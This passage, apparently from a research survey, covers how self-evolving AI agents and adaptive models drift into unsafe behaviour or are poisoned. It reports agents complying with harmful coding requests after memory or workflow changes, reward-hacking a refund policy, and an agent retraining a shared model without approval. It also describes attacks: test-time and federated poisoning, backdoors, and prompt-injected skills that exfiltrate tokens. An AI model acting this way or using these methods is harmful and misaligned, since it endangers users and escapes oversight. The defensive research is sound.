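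*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested this and three other ways self-evolving agents might become less safe. The paper uses the term "misevolution" for an agent's drift into unsafe behaviour through its own learning. The experiments cover changes to an agent's model, memory, tools and workflow (the sequence of steps it follows to handle a task).

For the model pathway, they compared published models before and after self-training. Four were Qwen2.5 models with 7 or 14 billion parameters, trained with Absolute-Zero, a method in which a model sets itself coding problems, solves them and learns from the results. They also tested a Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion parameters, trained with AgentGen, which generates environments and planning tasks for an agent. Safety scores fell in every model. They then ran Absolute-Zero on two of the smaller models for 200 steps and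 measured safety every ten steps. Safety trended gradually downward.

Some of the Absolute-Zero models started from base versions, which developers usually release before most safety training. AgentGen started from a model already trained to follow instructions, so its decline is stronger evidence that safety training was lost than theirs is.

SEAgent learns to operate a computer by practising on tasks it has recently failed. Before this self-training, it refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites. Afterwards, it carried out the instructions and clicked on the sites. When Shao and colleagues gave one evolved Absolute-Zero model brief new safety training, the share of its responses that were safe rose only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. Other methods try to preserve safety training while a model learns.

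### Misevolution without changing the weights

An agent can also become less safe while its weights stay fixed. Shao and colleagues tested SE-Agent, a coding agent that summarises strategies from past work and consults them later. They ran it on a Qwen3 coding model with 480 billion parameters. After the agent had spent three rounds on ordinary software problems, they asked it to write malicious programs while its saved strategies were in its context window. They also tested AgentNet's memory, which stores past successes and failures, and AFlow, a program that searches for the workflow that scores best on a task.

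| What changed | System tested | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | SE-Agent | Harmful coding requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Memory | SE-Agent | Harmful coding requests fulfilled | 0.6% | 20.6% |
| Memory | AgentNet's memory with seven models | Unsafe actions in sales, service, medicine and finance | 0% | 71.8% on average |
| Workflow | AFlow | Harmful coding requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% |
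| Workflow | AFlow | Harmful coding requests fulfilled | 54.4% | 83.1% |

The SE-Agent result is striking because nothing in its work had required malicious code. But the comparison is between an agent with memory and one without, so some of the fall could come from placing a long block of coding advice before the request, whatever the advice said. A test with equally long but irrelevant text would help separate these explanations.

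In the AgentNet experiment, the models faced 40 cases, each with a history of actions and feedback that made a shortcut look successful. In a medical case, an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro told a patient who had been shot to take deep breaths, because reassurance had worked well with earlier patients. This is a form of reward hacking that requires no training, only a model that generalizes wrongly from its past ratings. GPT-5 had the lowest rate of unsafe actions and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest.

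Researchers wrote those histories by hand. In a further test, they let a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model build up its own history over 100 rounds of simulated customer service. Safety held steady until round 60 and then collapsed. According to the logs, some time after round 50 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. Each check used only ten test questions, so the exact timing is uncertain. Still, a single rewarded mistake seems to have been enough, which would make this kind of fault hard to predict by watching for a gradual decline.

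Telling the agents to treat memories as references and decide for themselves reduced unsafe actions in the AgentNet cases from 71.8% to 51.4% and raised SE-Agent's refusal rate to 66.9%. This partly supports the team's suspicion that agents rely too heavily on past experience, though much of the problem remained.

AFlow started with a single step that wrote an answer. After 20 rounds of optimisation on harmless coding problems, its best workflow wrote three answers, then combined them or chose among them. This final step tended to prefer the most detailed answer, which is rarely a refusal. That probably explains why the workflow refused less often. If one attempt refuses 36.3% of the time and the attempts are independent, all three will refuse 4.8% of the time, close to the 5.6% observed. Attempts at the same request are not really independent, so the match may be partly luck. The workflow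 contained no instruction to be less careful, and a person reviewing it would probably have approved it.

To test whether agents reuse tools safely, Shao and colleagues gave them two tasks in a row. The first was harmless, such as writing a tool to unpack a compressed folder. In the second, the agent might reuse that tool on a folder designed to overwrite files elsewhere on the computer. Across 25 such pairs, the eight models behaved unsafely 65.5% of the time on average, ranging from 56% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) to 76% (GPT-4o). Some failures came from faulty tools, and others from using sound tools without the necessary checks. In a separate example, an agent built a tool to remove names and phone numbers from customer records, then used it on medical records, where it left ages and postcodes that could identify patients.

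These rates are harder to interpret than the memory results because there is no comparison with an agent that writes a new tool for the second task. Current models write insecure code anyway, so saving a tool may add little risk in any one case, but one faulty tool can be reused in hundreds of later tasks. The team also asked six models to turn software projects containing hidden malicious code into tools. The best model refused only 7.28% of the time, but this result concerns security more than misevolution because someone has to plant the code.

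The problem persists in newer models. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) examines agents that build up memories and agents that create and reuse tools. This is part of a wider assessment whose models include GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Unsafe shortcuts learned from memory and faulty tools that spread into later work both remained at "non-negligible levels", and safety reminders in the prompt gave only superficial protection. The two studies come from the same laboratory and share several researchers, so the later one extends the earlier findings but does not independently confirm them.

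### An agent that retrained itself

In all these experiments, a designer had given the agent some way to learn. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026 by the AI security company Irregular, describes an agent that found its own way to learn.

The researchers set up a system in which one open-weights model (a model whose weights anyone can download and alter) ran both a coding agent and an application that the agent maintained. The application translated plain English into kelp, a query language they had invented, and it initially got every test query wrong. The researchers told the agent that users were receiving incorrect outputs and asked it to make the system handle the queries correctly. They did not mention training, but the agent had access to the application's code, the model's weights, training tools, and the means to deploy a new model.

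The agent decided that the model was causing the problem, trained it further and replaced it with the new version. The new model then ran both the application and all future copies of the agent.

Agents were more likely to propose retraining when they had access to the weights and training tools, and less likely when the application itself offered a clear fix. Capable models proposed retraining even when nothing in the task or the code suggested it, although they completed the whole process less reliably. A company therefore cannot prevent this behaviour just by leaving training out of its instructions.

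Irregular also showed that a model retrained in such an update absorbed sensitive information and could later reproduce it without access to the original source. In another demonstration, retraining removed a refusal that the model had learned. Both changes reached every service and agent that used the shared model, including those with no connection to kelp.

The experiment gives no reason to think the agent was seeking to change itself. Retraining is an ordinary way to fix a model that does not know a language, and an engineer with the same access might have done the same. But the agent was asked to repair one application, and it changed a model that several applications used without anyone separately approving the change. The experiment also shows that whether a model is frozen depends partly on which people and systems have permission to overwrite it.

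### Proposed routes to value change

The failures above concern particular behaviours, such as giving refunds or writing malicious code. Some safety researchers argue that continual learning could also change a language model's goals and values, meaning what it pursues across many situations. They propose three ways this could happen in agents more capable of learning than today's, but no experiment has yet established any of them.

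A system that keeps learning can become unsafe when its developer loses control over how its lessons generalise. Before release, a developer can remove training tasks that reward bad behaviour. After release, an agent learns from whatever job it has, and some jobs reward bad behaviour. The researchers compare this to people who bill by the hour and become less honest about their time. An agent that learned to exaggerate in sales calls might become less honest elsewhere. Liu and colleagues provide some experimental support for this, having found that contaminating 1–5% of the data was enough to trigger dishonesty in other areas. But they were testing the effect of corrupted data on a model, and it is unknown how often real work would supply such data.

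A learning system could also become unsafe through what the researcher Richard Ngo calls value systematisation, in which an agent comes to see its existing values as special cases of something simpler and broader. For example, a person may start with ordinary moral rules and conclude that only total happiness matters. That could lead them to care more about animals, or to excuse terrible acts. An adaptive model that reasoned this way could store the conclusion and keep acting on it.

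The argument depends on whether a working agent would question its goals at all. Some researchers think it would, arguing that planning already involves asking whether a smaller goal is worth pursuing, and that the same habit could extend to larger ones. They acknowledge that other researchers disagree. An agent can ask whether a step serves its instructions without asking whether to follow them, and developers may be able to train agents to ask only the first question.

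Values might also spread between copies of a system through shared memories or shared updates. Alex Mallen argues that this would favour dangerous values, because only copies that want lasting influence have a reason to pass that desire to future copies. Some chatbot personas have already persuaded users to post text that recreates the personas in other chats, although the users did the copying.

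The little direct evidence on agents that learn from each other is mildly reassuring. Liu and colleagues monitored agents built with OpenClaw as they interacted on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and concluded that these interactions may not reduce safety. They measured safety performance, which could stay the same while the agents' goals changed, so the result does not settle Mallen's argument.

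All three routes would be more dangerous if updates could take an agent arbitrarily far from the version its developer tested, and if nobody could read what it had learned. Written memories are easier to inspect than weights, which is a good reason to prefer them. But they are also much easier to copy, so values could spread more easily through them.

### From the laboratory to products

The experiments are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does. Most of the agents that Shao and colleagues tested were research systems, and the agents received harmful requests directly. A commercial product may also filter requests, block accounts and test each update before release, so SE-Agent's 54.4% refusal rate is not an estimate for any product. The hand-written memories in the AgentNet cases were designed to mislead, while real customer histories are messier and a false pattern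 may be less obvious in them. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and companies have since released much stronger ones.

Other differences could make products less safe than the experiments suggest. Shao and colleagues' longest runs lasted 200 training steps or 100 rounds of conversation, while a customer service agent might handle that many conversations in a morning. It would also deal with real customers, some of whom would soon notice that it gave refunds easily.

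Irregular's result depends mostly on permissions. It applies to a company that runs an open-weights model on its own computers and gives a coding agent broad access to those computers, but not to a business that uses a model through ChatGPT, because OpenAI keeps the weights.

The evidence from products is strongest for proxy optimisation, since the GPT-4o update changed the behaviour of a model that the public was using. The evidence for memory is much weaker. OpenAI has seen users' memories make sycophancy worse in some cases but reports no evidence that they increase it broadly. This effect is far smaller than the collapse in the simulated refund experiment.

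## How can an attacker corrupt what a deployed model learns?

An attacker can corrupt an adaptive model by supplying some of the data or feedback it learns from, which is known as poisoning. Some attackers want the model to make more mistakes on everyone's inputs. Others plant a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a trigger, such as a particular sticker on a road sign. An attacker has to reach a frozen model's training data before release to poison it, but may be able to poison an adaptive model through ordinary use. The attacks described here change a model's parameters, unlike those that poison an agent's memories or skills.

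### A moving average under attack

Many update rules keep a running estimate and nudge it towards each new input:

new estimate = (1 − a) × old estimate + a × input

The number a sets how far each input moves the estimate. Suppose the program that predicts delivery times has a = 0.01 and a correct estimate of 30 minutes. An attacker submits false reports of 90 minutes. Each report closes 1% of the remaining gap, so n reports in a row close 1 − 0.99ⁿ of the original gap. A hundred of them move the estimate about 63% of the way, to 68 minutes. Honest reports then pull it back at the same rate, but after a hundred of those it is still about 14 minutes too high.

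Attackers usually have to share the stream with honest users. If a fraction p of the reports is false, the estimate settles, on average, away from the truth by p times the distance between the false value and the true one. With 5% false reports, that error is 3 minutes. Lowering a slows the drift but does not change where the estimate ends up.

The program's designer can therefore try to reduce either p or the distance. Limiting how many reports each account can submit reduces p, unless the attacker opens more accounts. To reduce the distance, the program could treat any report more than 5 minutes from its estimate as exactly 5 minutes away. A hundred false reports in a row would then add 5 minutes to the estimate instead of 38. If a steady 5% of reports were false, they would add about 16 seconds instead of 3 minutes. Knowing about this cap wouldn't help the attacker much, because a bigger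 lie has no more effect. But the cap also slows learning from honest reports. If roadworks really pushed deliveries to 90 minutes, the program would need 1,100 orders to get within 5 minutes of the truth, instead of about 250.

Neural networks are harder to protect than a single average because one update changes many parameters at once, and an attacker can calculate inputs that have an unusually large effect. For a network, p times the distance is a rough guide, not an upper limit.

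### Test-time adaptation

Many image models contain layers that rescale their internal signals using an average and spread. Test-time adaptation often recalculates these two values from the current batch of inputs, so one user's image can affect how the model classifies another's. Some methods also adjust a few weights to make the model more confident in its answers.

Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023) were the first to exploit this, in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*. They put malicious images into batches of 200 and tried to make the model give somebody else's unaltered image a label they chose. On ImageNet-C, a set of artificially degraded photographs, ten malicious images succeeded in more than 92% of trials against each of the six adaptation methods they tested. On CIFAR-10-C, which has smaller images and fewer classes, ten succeeded in about a quarter of trials, and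 it took forty to exceed 80%.

In *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models*, Cong, He and colleagues (2023) attacked without seeing the model, by training a substitute on similar data and using it to make poisoned images. Ten of these images cut one model's accuracy from 76.20% to 41.83%. When they mixed poisoned images into the stream at a ratio of 0.1, accuracy fell by only 6.13 percentage points. None of the four defences they tried, including training on adversarial examples, was effective.

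One of the methods Cong and colleagues attacked, DUA, is a moving average. The weight it gives each new input, a, starts near 0.1 and falls towards 0.005 as DUA processes more inputs. With their settings, ten poisoned inputs would move the average about 55% of the way to the attacker's value if they arrived first, but only about 5% of the way if they arrived after a had settled. A system like this is therefore most vulnerable just after release or a reset.

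*On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2024) argues that the early attacks relied on unrealistic assumptions. Wu and colleagues' attacker could see the model's current parameters and other users' images, which a customer of an online service normally can't. Cong and colleagues' attacker could inject all the poisoned data before anyone else used the model. Su and colleagues' attacker knows only the original model, which may be a public download, and submits poisoned images alongside other users' ordinary ones.

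Under these conditions, the damage depended heavily on the adaptation method. The strongest attack on TENT, a simple method that makes the model more confident, raised its error rate on CIFAR-10-C from 19.7% to 73.9%. The same attack raised the error rate of CoTTA, a more cautious method, from 16.5% to only 17.5%. Without adaptation, the error rate was 43.8%, so an operator who expected attacks would do better to switch TENT off but keep CoTTA on. These figures assume a powerful attacker who poisons half of all inputs. Concentrating the poison in a short period raised CoTTA's error rate further, to 20.9%.

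Su and colleagues then added protections from the more robust methods, one after another, to a simple method like TENT. Ignoring inputs that the model was unsure about reduced the error rate under the strongest attack from 73.9% to 35.9%. Requiring consistent answers on altered copies of each image reduced it to 20.1%. Averaging the weights over time, so that no single update had much effect, reduced it to 19.8%, almost the same as the rate without an attack.

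These protections work less well against an attacker with a narrower goal. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) describes an attack that makes a model misclassify images containing a trigger while keeping its other answers close to normal. The attacker's images must be in the same batch as the victim's, but the attacker doesn't need to know which adaptation method the service uses. The attack succeeded about 90% of the time.

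Filtering out uncertain inputs did not stop the attack, because the model's predictions were more confident on the poisoned images than on ordinary ones. Averaging the weights over time reduced the attack's success rate to about 13%, but blurring, cropping or flipping the poisoned images raised it again to about 41%. The attack also succeeded about 80% of the time against a defence called MedBN. As *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) explains, MedBN replaces the batch average with a median so that a few harmful inputs have less influence. For example, the average of 4, 5, 5, 6 and 100 is 24, but the median is 5. This works well against a few extreme values but less well against inputs that each shift the median slightly.

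Nguyen and Nguyen did not tailor their attack to averaging or medians, so a tailored attack might do even better. Their results are consistent with those of Su and colleagues, who measured errors across all users' images, because a method can keep its overall error rate low and still give an attacker control over a few chosen images.

Wu and colleagues tested another defence that blends the batch's statistics with fixed ones from the original training. Together with related changes, this cut their attack's success by about half on an ordinary model, but an attacker could overcome it by adding more malicious images. They also point out that a model can adapt to each input separately. This stops one user's image from affecting another's within a batch, but such methods usually perform worse.

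### Making a model forget

In continual learning, an attacker can make a model forget what it has already learned. The BrainWash attack does this by poisoning the current task's data so that training on it causes catastrophic forgetting of earlier tasks.

A common protection against forgetting is replay, in which the system stores a small sample of old examples and mixes some into each round of new training. Sharshar, Kummari and Guizani (2026), in *Amnesia*, show that an attacker can use replay to harm the model without altering any examples. Their attacker is an insider who controls only which stored examples the system replays. An audit checks that the number of replayed examples stays the same and that the mix of classes stays close to normal.

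Within those limits, the attack uses the model's recorded errors to estimate which classes would do most harm if replayed, and replays those more often. The number of replayed examples is fixed, so the model gets less practice on the other classes. On Split CIFAR-10, where a model learns ten types of object two at a time, the attack reduced final accuracy from 50.4% to 29.3%. A more aggressive version reduced it to 25.1% but was easier to detect, because it broke the audit's limit in about 6% of ten-batch windows, compared with 0.2% for the milder version.

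Sharshar and colleagues also compared Amnesia with BrainWash and two other attacks that poison the training data itself. These attacks left the model with even lower accuracy, between 15.8% and 25.5%, but they did not have to pass an audit.

Amnesia's effect is surprisingly large, given that in 95% of batches its milder version used no more than about 5% of the deviation that the audit allowed. When Sharshar and colleagues favoured high-error examples without shifting the class mix, the accuracy of a replay method called ER-ACE rose from 65.2% to 68.6%. Shifting the mix without targeting harmful classes reduced accuracy to 45.1% and was much easier to detect, while the full attack reduced it to 34.2%. The experiments don't show why such a small shift does so much damage, so independent replication would be valuable.

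Proposed defences include tamper-proof logs, a public source of randomness for choosing examples, and audits that check more than class counts. Sharshar and colleagues have not tested them. An audit of class counts alone is not enough, because their attacker knows the rule and plans around it.

### Backdoors that survive further learning

Continued learning can also work against the attacker by making the model forget a backdoor. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2024) planted three well-known types of backdoor in a model during the first of five tasks. All three failed after the model had learned two or three more tasks. The model's attention had moved from the trigger to more useful features, such as a dog's face.

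Guo and colleagues then designed backdoors that can survive later training because they are stored in parts of the network that hardly change once it has learned a task. In one test, the neurons that mattered most for the first task changed by an average of 0.05 over the next four tasks, compared with 0.36 for neurons chosen at random. One version of the attack hides in the software that calculates the model's errors during training, which a developer might have downloaded from a public site. The other needs control over the training of just one task. Both had high success rates across six continual learning algorithms and evaded two existing defences, SentiNet and I-BAU.

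Several continual learning methods prevent forgetting by discouraging changes to important weights. This also protects any backdoor in those weights, so a system that forgets less may keep an attacker's changes for longer.

One defence is to test each update on trusted, held-out examples that the attacker cannot change, and reject it if performance falls. This can catch general damage, but it usually misses a backdoor because the trusted examples don't contain the trigger. It can also miss gradual damage. If a developer accepts any update that loses less than half a percentage point relative to the previous version, twenty updates could lose almost ten points. Comparing every update with one fixed version would prevent this, but an attacker who knows what the test covers can still target something it leaves out.

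### Which attacks can a defence withstand?

Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, work out when a defence can guarantee that a model will eventually learn the right answer. They study methods that penalise moving the weights too far in one update, and assume the attacker can see the model and its data. Whether a guarantee is possible depends on how many tasks the attacker poisons, how large each attack is, and whether the poison pushes the model in a consistent direction or averages out to zero.

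| Tasks poisoned | Size of each attack | Direction | Is success guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant share | Limited | Consistent | No |
| A constant share | Unlimited | Either | No |
| A fixed number | Unlimited | Either | Yes, if the system checks consecutive updates |
| A constant share | Limited | Averages to zero | Yes, and faster if the system adjusts its penalty |

In the delivery program, false reports cancel out over time if some are 20 minutes too high and others are 20 minutes too low, but not if they are all 20 minutes too high. Reports that are always too high also look exactly like the ones honest customers would send if the roads became busier. Hu and Duan give essentially this reason for the first row. A defence that filters out every consistent shift would also stop the model from learning about real ones.

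One proposed defence against attacks on a fixed number of tasks compares each update with the one before. A sudden jump may mean that the new task is poisoned, or that a clean task is correcting earlier poison. The system calculates a score that removes the influence of older tasks, and if the score is unusually high, it discards both of the latest updates. In tests with 100 tasks, 10 of them poisoned, the method detected every attack. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 stayed close to that of an unattacked model, but it was also fairly stable without the defence, so accuracy alone would have given little warning of the attack.

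The guarantee also covers attackers who know the detection threshold. If the number of poisoned tasks stays fixed, any attack weak enough to stay below the threshold is too weak to stop the model from learning the right answer. However, the proof applies to linear models where the attacker changes only the labels. A "no" in the table means that in some cases no method of this type can guarantee success, though an attack may still fail.

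For attacks that are frequent but average out to zero, Hu and Duan adjust the penalty to protect the directions in which the model is most sensitive, which improved accuracy in their tests. A replay method called iCaRL resisted occasional attacks better than a standard penalty method because its clean stored examples limited how far the attacks could shift the model, but it did much worse when attacks were frequent. A developer therefore needs a threat model before choosing between replay and a penalty.

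### Malicious participants in federated learning

In federated learning, if the server takes a plain average of the participants' parameter changes, a single participant can move that average by any amount. Suppose 99 phones each send a change of 1 for some parameter, and an attacker with one more phone wants the average to be 5. The attacker can do this by sending 401. The server never sees the data on anyone's phone, so it can't check whether that change came from real examples.

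Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed in *How to Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) that one attacker taking part in one round of training could give the shared model a backdoor that worked immediately and every time.

Robust aggregation replaces the plain average with something harder to distort. If the server takes the median in the example above, the result is 1 whatever the attacker sends. If it instead caps each change at 2, the attacker can raise the average only from 1 to 1.01. Both rules can also limit the influence of honest participants whose changes look like an attacker's. A hospital with unusual patients, for example, may send an unusual change that a median will mostly ignore.

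Several attackers working together can also send changes that are harmful but not extreme. In *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2020), Fang and colleagues designed such attacks against particular aggregation rules meant to resist poisoning. The attacks substantially raised the error rates of models trained with those rules. Robust aggregation thus makes attacks harder, but an attacker with enough devices and some knowledge of the rule can still do damage.

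The practical risk to federated learning depends on how many participants an attacker controls. Shejwalkar and colleagues argued in *Back to the Drawing Board* (2022) that earlier research had often assumed unrealistic attackers. Under conditions closer to those of real products, they found federated learning highly robust even with simple defences that need little computation. This finding is less reassuring for small groups of participants. An attacker would need thousands of devices to control even 0.1% of the millions of phones running a keyboard app, whereas one compromised hospital is 20% of a group of five that train a model together.

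Federated systems can also adapt while in use. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) presents an attack on systems in which each participant's model adjusts itself to unlabelled inputs. Checks on the changes that participants send during ordinary training might not detect poison introduced during this adaptation.

### Why 250 documents may not be enough

Poisoning a language model may take very little data. In 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to give a language model a backdoor, so that a trigger phrase made it produce gibberish. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. Roughly the same number worked for models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the largest had learned from more than 20 times as much text as the smallest.

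The study concerned training before release, when a model learns directly from text that a developer has collected, much of it from public websites. For a model that learns after release, 250 poisoned conversations may not be enough to implant a backdoor. Composer learns from users' reactions, so an attacker would have to get the model to produce the unwanted behaviour and then make it look successful. The developer may also test each update, and later updates may erase the backdoor, as they did with the ordinary backdoors that Guo and colleagues tested.

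Online updates could also be easier to poison. An update may use far less data than the original training, so 250 malicious examples could be a large share of the update's data. The attacker can also see how the model responds and try again. Only experiments on systems that learn from live feedback can show which of these effects is stronger.

### Automated architecture search

Automated machine learning can make a model easier to attack even when nobody has interfered with the search. *On the Security Risks of AutoML* (Pang et al., 2022) compared models from ten architecture search methods with human-designed models. The automatically designed models tended to be more vulnerable to poisoning, to inputs altered to cause mistakes, and to attempts to copy them.

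Pang and colleagues trace this to the way most search methods favour candidates that learn quickly at the start, because training every candidate fully would take too much computation. The features that help a model learn quickly also tend to make effective attacks easier to calculate. They suggest using deeper structures and fewer connections that skip layers.

The pattern may depend on the task. *On Adversarial Robustness: A Neural Architecture Search Perspective* (Devaguptapu et al., 2021) reports that automatically designed models were more robust than human-designed ones to small changes in their inputs on small datasets and simple tasks, but less robust on larger datasets or harder tasks. The study did not test poisoning, so its results only partly check those of Pang and colleagues.

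A company that repeats its model search on new data needs to test the security of each newly selected model, because it may have a different structure and different weaknesses from the last. The company could include resistance to attack in the score used to select a model. It would also need to protect the data used to calculate that score, since an attacker who can change the data may be able to influence which model is selected.

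## How are agents attacked through their memories, skills and tools?

An attacker can corrupt a self-evolving agent without changing its weights, by getting it to save a harmful instruction among its memories, skills or tools. These attacks often begin with prompt injection, in which an agent reads content such as a web page or an email and follows instructions hidden in it as if its user had given them. Prompt injection can make a frozen agent do harm during a session, but the instruction disappears when the session ends. An agent that learns may save the instruction and act on it weeks later.

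Lin and colleagues describe MINJA, an attack that plants false memories in an agent using only ordinary queries, without access to the agent's files. The attacker words the queries so that the agent turns them into lasting memories when it takes notes.

### From a document to a stored skill

One of Lin and colleagues' test cases shows how this works in Hermes, an open-source assistant that people run on their own computers and connect to services such as Slack and WhatsApp. Every few turns, its background program reviews the conversation and may convert part of it into a skill, a reusable file of Python code.

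The attack begins when Hermes reads a document containing a hidden instruction to send out a login token, a string of characters that works like a password. The background program then reviews the session and writes a skill with a function that appears to check whether a token is valid but also sends it to an outside address. In a later session, the user makes a harmless request, and Hermes retrieves the skill because it looks relevant. Hermes runs the code, and the attacker receives the token.

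By that point the user may have deleted the document, and the new request contains nothing suspicious. The skill is also harder to recognise as an attack than the original, explicit instruction to send the token to an outsider, because the generated code looks like a routine utility.

The same instruction could also be stored as a memory, which affects the agent only when the agent retrieves it. If it is stored as a workflow rule, such as one to pay a certain supplier without asking, it could affect every task the rule covers.

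### Hermes and OpenClaw

Lin and colleagues wrote 40 attack scenarios, ten each against integrity, confidentiality, availability and privacy, and ran each three times with GPT-5 as the underlying model. All 40 payloads persisted when they went through Hermes's background review, which skips the security scanner by default.

Hermes does scan skills that users install from its hub, so the team sent the same payloads through that route. The scanner blocked only one of the 40, a chain of skills that together performed an unauthorised action. It flagged three others in one run out of three, but those attacks still succeeded. Turning the scanner on for background review would therefore probably not have helped much.

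OpenClaw, another open-source assistant, queued all 40 payloads for the user's approval. Lin and colleagues count this as blocking every attack, but the test ended before a user approved or rejected any of them. A user might well approve the token skill, since it looks like a routine utility.

The study covers only two programs, in the versions available in June 2026, and the researchers wrote the scenarios themselves. They counted an attack as successful if its payload persisted, whether or not it later did harm. Some of the paper's figures also conflict. The scanner blocked one payload in 40 according to the results section, but five in eight according to the conclusion. This does not affect the main finding, because the background review never used the scanner.

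The case study is part of a broader account of where an attacker could influence a self-evolving agent. Lin and colleagues divide an agent into five modules.

| Module | What it contains | Example of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Brain | The model's weights | Manipulating the rewards it learns from |
| Cognitive resource | Memories, prompts and user profiles | Planting a false memory |
| Execution | Tools and skills | Supplying a tool with hidden harmful code |
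| Self-design | The agent's workflow and its own code | Steering it to remove a safety check |
| Collective | Groups of agents that share knowledge | Adding a compromised agent to the group |

They then consider each module at five stages: setting the agent up, proposing a change, evaluating it, committing it to the agent's state, and serving users. Of the 25 combinations of module and stage, they rate 17 as critical, meaning that no effective defence exists, and seven as high, meaning that current defences are insufficient. The remaining one has a partial defence.

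These ratings are the researchers' judgements, based on published attacks and defences. Nobody has measured the risk in each cell, so the grid is more useful as a checklist. For example, Hermes's developers scanned skills that came from outside but not those the agent proposed itself, and a cell-by-cell review would probably have exposed that gap.

### From storage to harm

A stored payload does no damage until the agent uses it. *HarnessSafe* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the whole path from entry to damage with 328 cases on seven agent harnesses, the software around a model that stores its state, loads its tools and runs its steps. In each case, the attacker's content enters the agent, is stored, survives a boundary such as the start of a new session, and can then affect how the agent handles a request that is harmless in itself. An attack counts as successful only if there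 is evidence of an actual violation, such as a changed file, rather than just an unsafe plan.

Malicious content can end up in memories, skills, tools, session summaries or shared files, or pass to other agents that do part of the work. Tools are vulnerable partly because an agent reads a description of each tool to decide when and how to use it. An attacker who can edit the description can influence that decision without changing the tool's code. The harness may also save a tool's output, including any instructions hidden in it.

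In matched comparisons, attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time when every part of the path was present and at most 2.5% when the researchers removed any critical part. This is good evidence that the stored content caused the violations, since the later requests did little harm without it. It also suggests that a defender could block the attack at several points, although a real defence will rarely remove a part as completely as an experimenter can.

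Zhang and colleagues also score how early each attack stops, from 100 if the agent never touches the poisoned content to 0 if the whole attack succeeds. Two agents that each suffer two complete attacks in ten have the same attack success rate, but their scores can differ. An agent that never touches the poisoned content in the other eight attacks scores 80, while one that tries to carry out all eight and fails at the last step scores 16.

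GPT-5.6-Sol scored 39.4 in Claude Code and 62.3 in Codex CLI. In Claude Code, scores ranged from 22.7 to 58.7 depending on the model. A company therefore can't judge an agent's safety from tests of its model alone. The overall score can also be misleading, because the combination of model and agent software with the best overall result had the worst result for skills.

### Teaching an agent harmful skills

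In *EvoSkill Injection*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) attacked the process by which agents learn skills from experience. They gave agents records of conversations in which a user asks for something harmful, the assistant provides it, and the user praises the answer and asks the assistant to save the method. An agent that learns from apparent successes may then store the method as a skill.

The full attack has three stages. The success rates below are for AutoSkill, an agent that writes and refines its own skills, running on GPT-4o-mini.

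| Stage | What it measures | Success within four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | Whether the agent stores a harmful skill | 43.5% |
| Escalation | Whether it stores a more harmful version, presented as a routine improvement | 54.6% |
| Reinforcement | Whether praise leads it to store the harmful behaviour as its standard response | 49.9% |

The rate is higher for escalation than for generation because the later stages can create a harmful skill even if the first stage fails. Another model checked each result by starting a new session and asking questions designed to bring out the skill.

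Kim and colleagues then asked innocent-looking questions related to the stored skills. The share of harmful replies rose from 6.5% before the attack to 19.2% afterwards for AutoSkill, and from 5.5% to 32.5% for Voyager, the Minecraft agent. For a third agent, ExpeL, harmful replies rose from 8.8% to 15.2% and refusals rose from 16.2% to 51.0%, so the attack also made ExpeL less useful.

A model that resists storing harmful skills can still behave unsafely. Among the models tested in AutoSkill, DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the hardest to plant harmful skills in but had the highest rate of harmful replies after the attack, at 29.6%.

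The attack assumes that the attacker can write the assistant's side of the conversation as well as the user's, which a customer of an ordinary chat service cannot do. The results therefore apply most directly to agents that learn from imported or shared conversation logs. The main experiments also used an old model, GPT-4o-mini, as attacker, target and judge. A conventional jailbreak, which tries to talk the model into a harmful answer directly, produced more harmful replies than the skill attack, at 33.6%. But an attacker has to keep repeating a jailbreak, while a stored skill stays in place.

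Agents can also copy harmful skills. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* describes EVOMAL, an attack in which an agent imitates a planted skill, saves the imitation under a new name and retrieves it for later tasks. The imitation looks like the agent's own work, so a scanner that treats internally written skills as safe would let it through.

### When harmless information gains authority

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, which draws on 683 papers, argues that even harmless information can become unsafe when an agent gives it more authority, or applies it in more situations, than its source justifies.

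The survey gives the example of a sentence telling an agent to choose the fastest option for a particular user, even at a higher price. The sentence's power depends on where it appears. On a web page, it is only a claim about the user. If the agent saves it as a preference, it can affect that user's later tasks. As a workflow rule, it can affect many tasks, and as a default setting for a purchasing tool, it can cause the tool to spend money.

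The survey proposes a framework called SAVER (substrate, adaptation, violation, exposure and response) for analysing such cases. An investigator first identifies where the information is held (substrate) and what the agent did to it (adaptation), such as adding, summarising, retrieving or copying it. The investigator then asks which safety property failed (violation), where the failure became visible (exposure), and what could contain or repair it (response). For the office assistant that stored a wrong address for medical forms, the substrate is the shared memory and the adaptation is adding the wrong address to it. The violation is that the assistant treated one person's unchecked reply as authoritative for everyone. The failure became visible when forms went to the wrong place, and the response would be to correct the address and find everyone who had received it.

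SAVER's main advantage is that it follows one piece of information through the whole system. Checking each item separately can miss an attack that spreads its content over several items. For example, the survey describes FragFuse, which stores fragments of forbidden content in separate memories so that the meaning emerges only when the agent combines them.

SAVER organises evidence, but no experiment has shown that it helps investigators find more failures. According to the survey, many of its cases are familiar security problems, such as privilege escalation, in which something gains permissions it should not have. Ordinary access controls may be enough when the harmful influence stays in one place.

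### Recording where information came from

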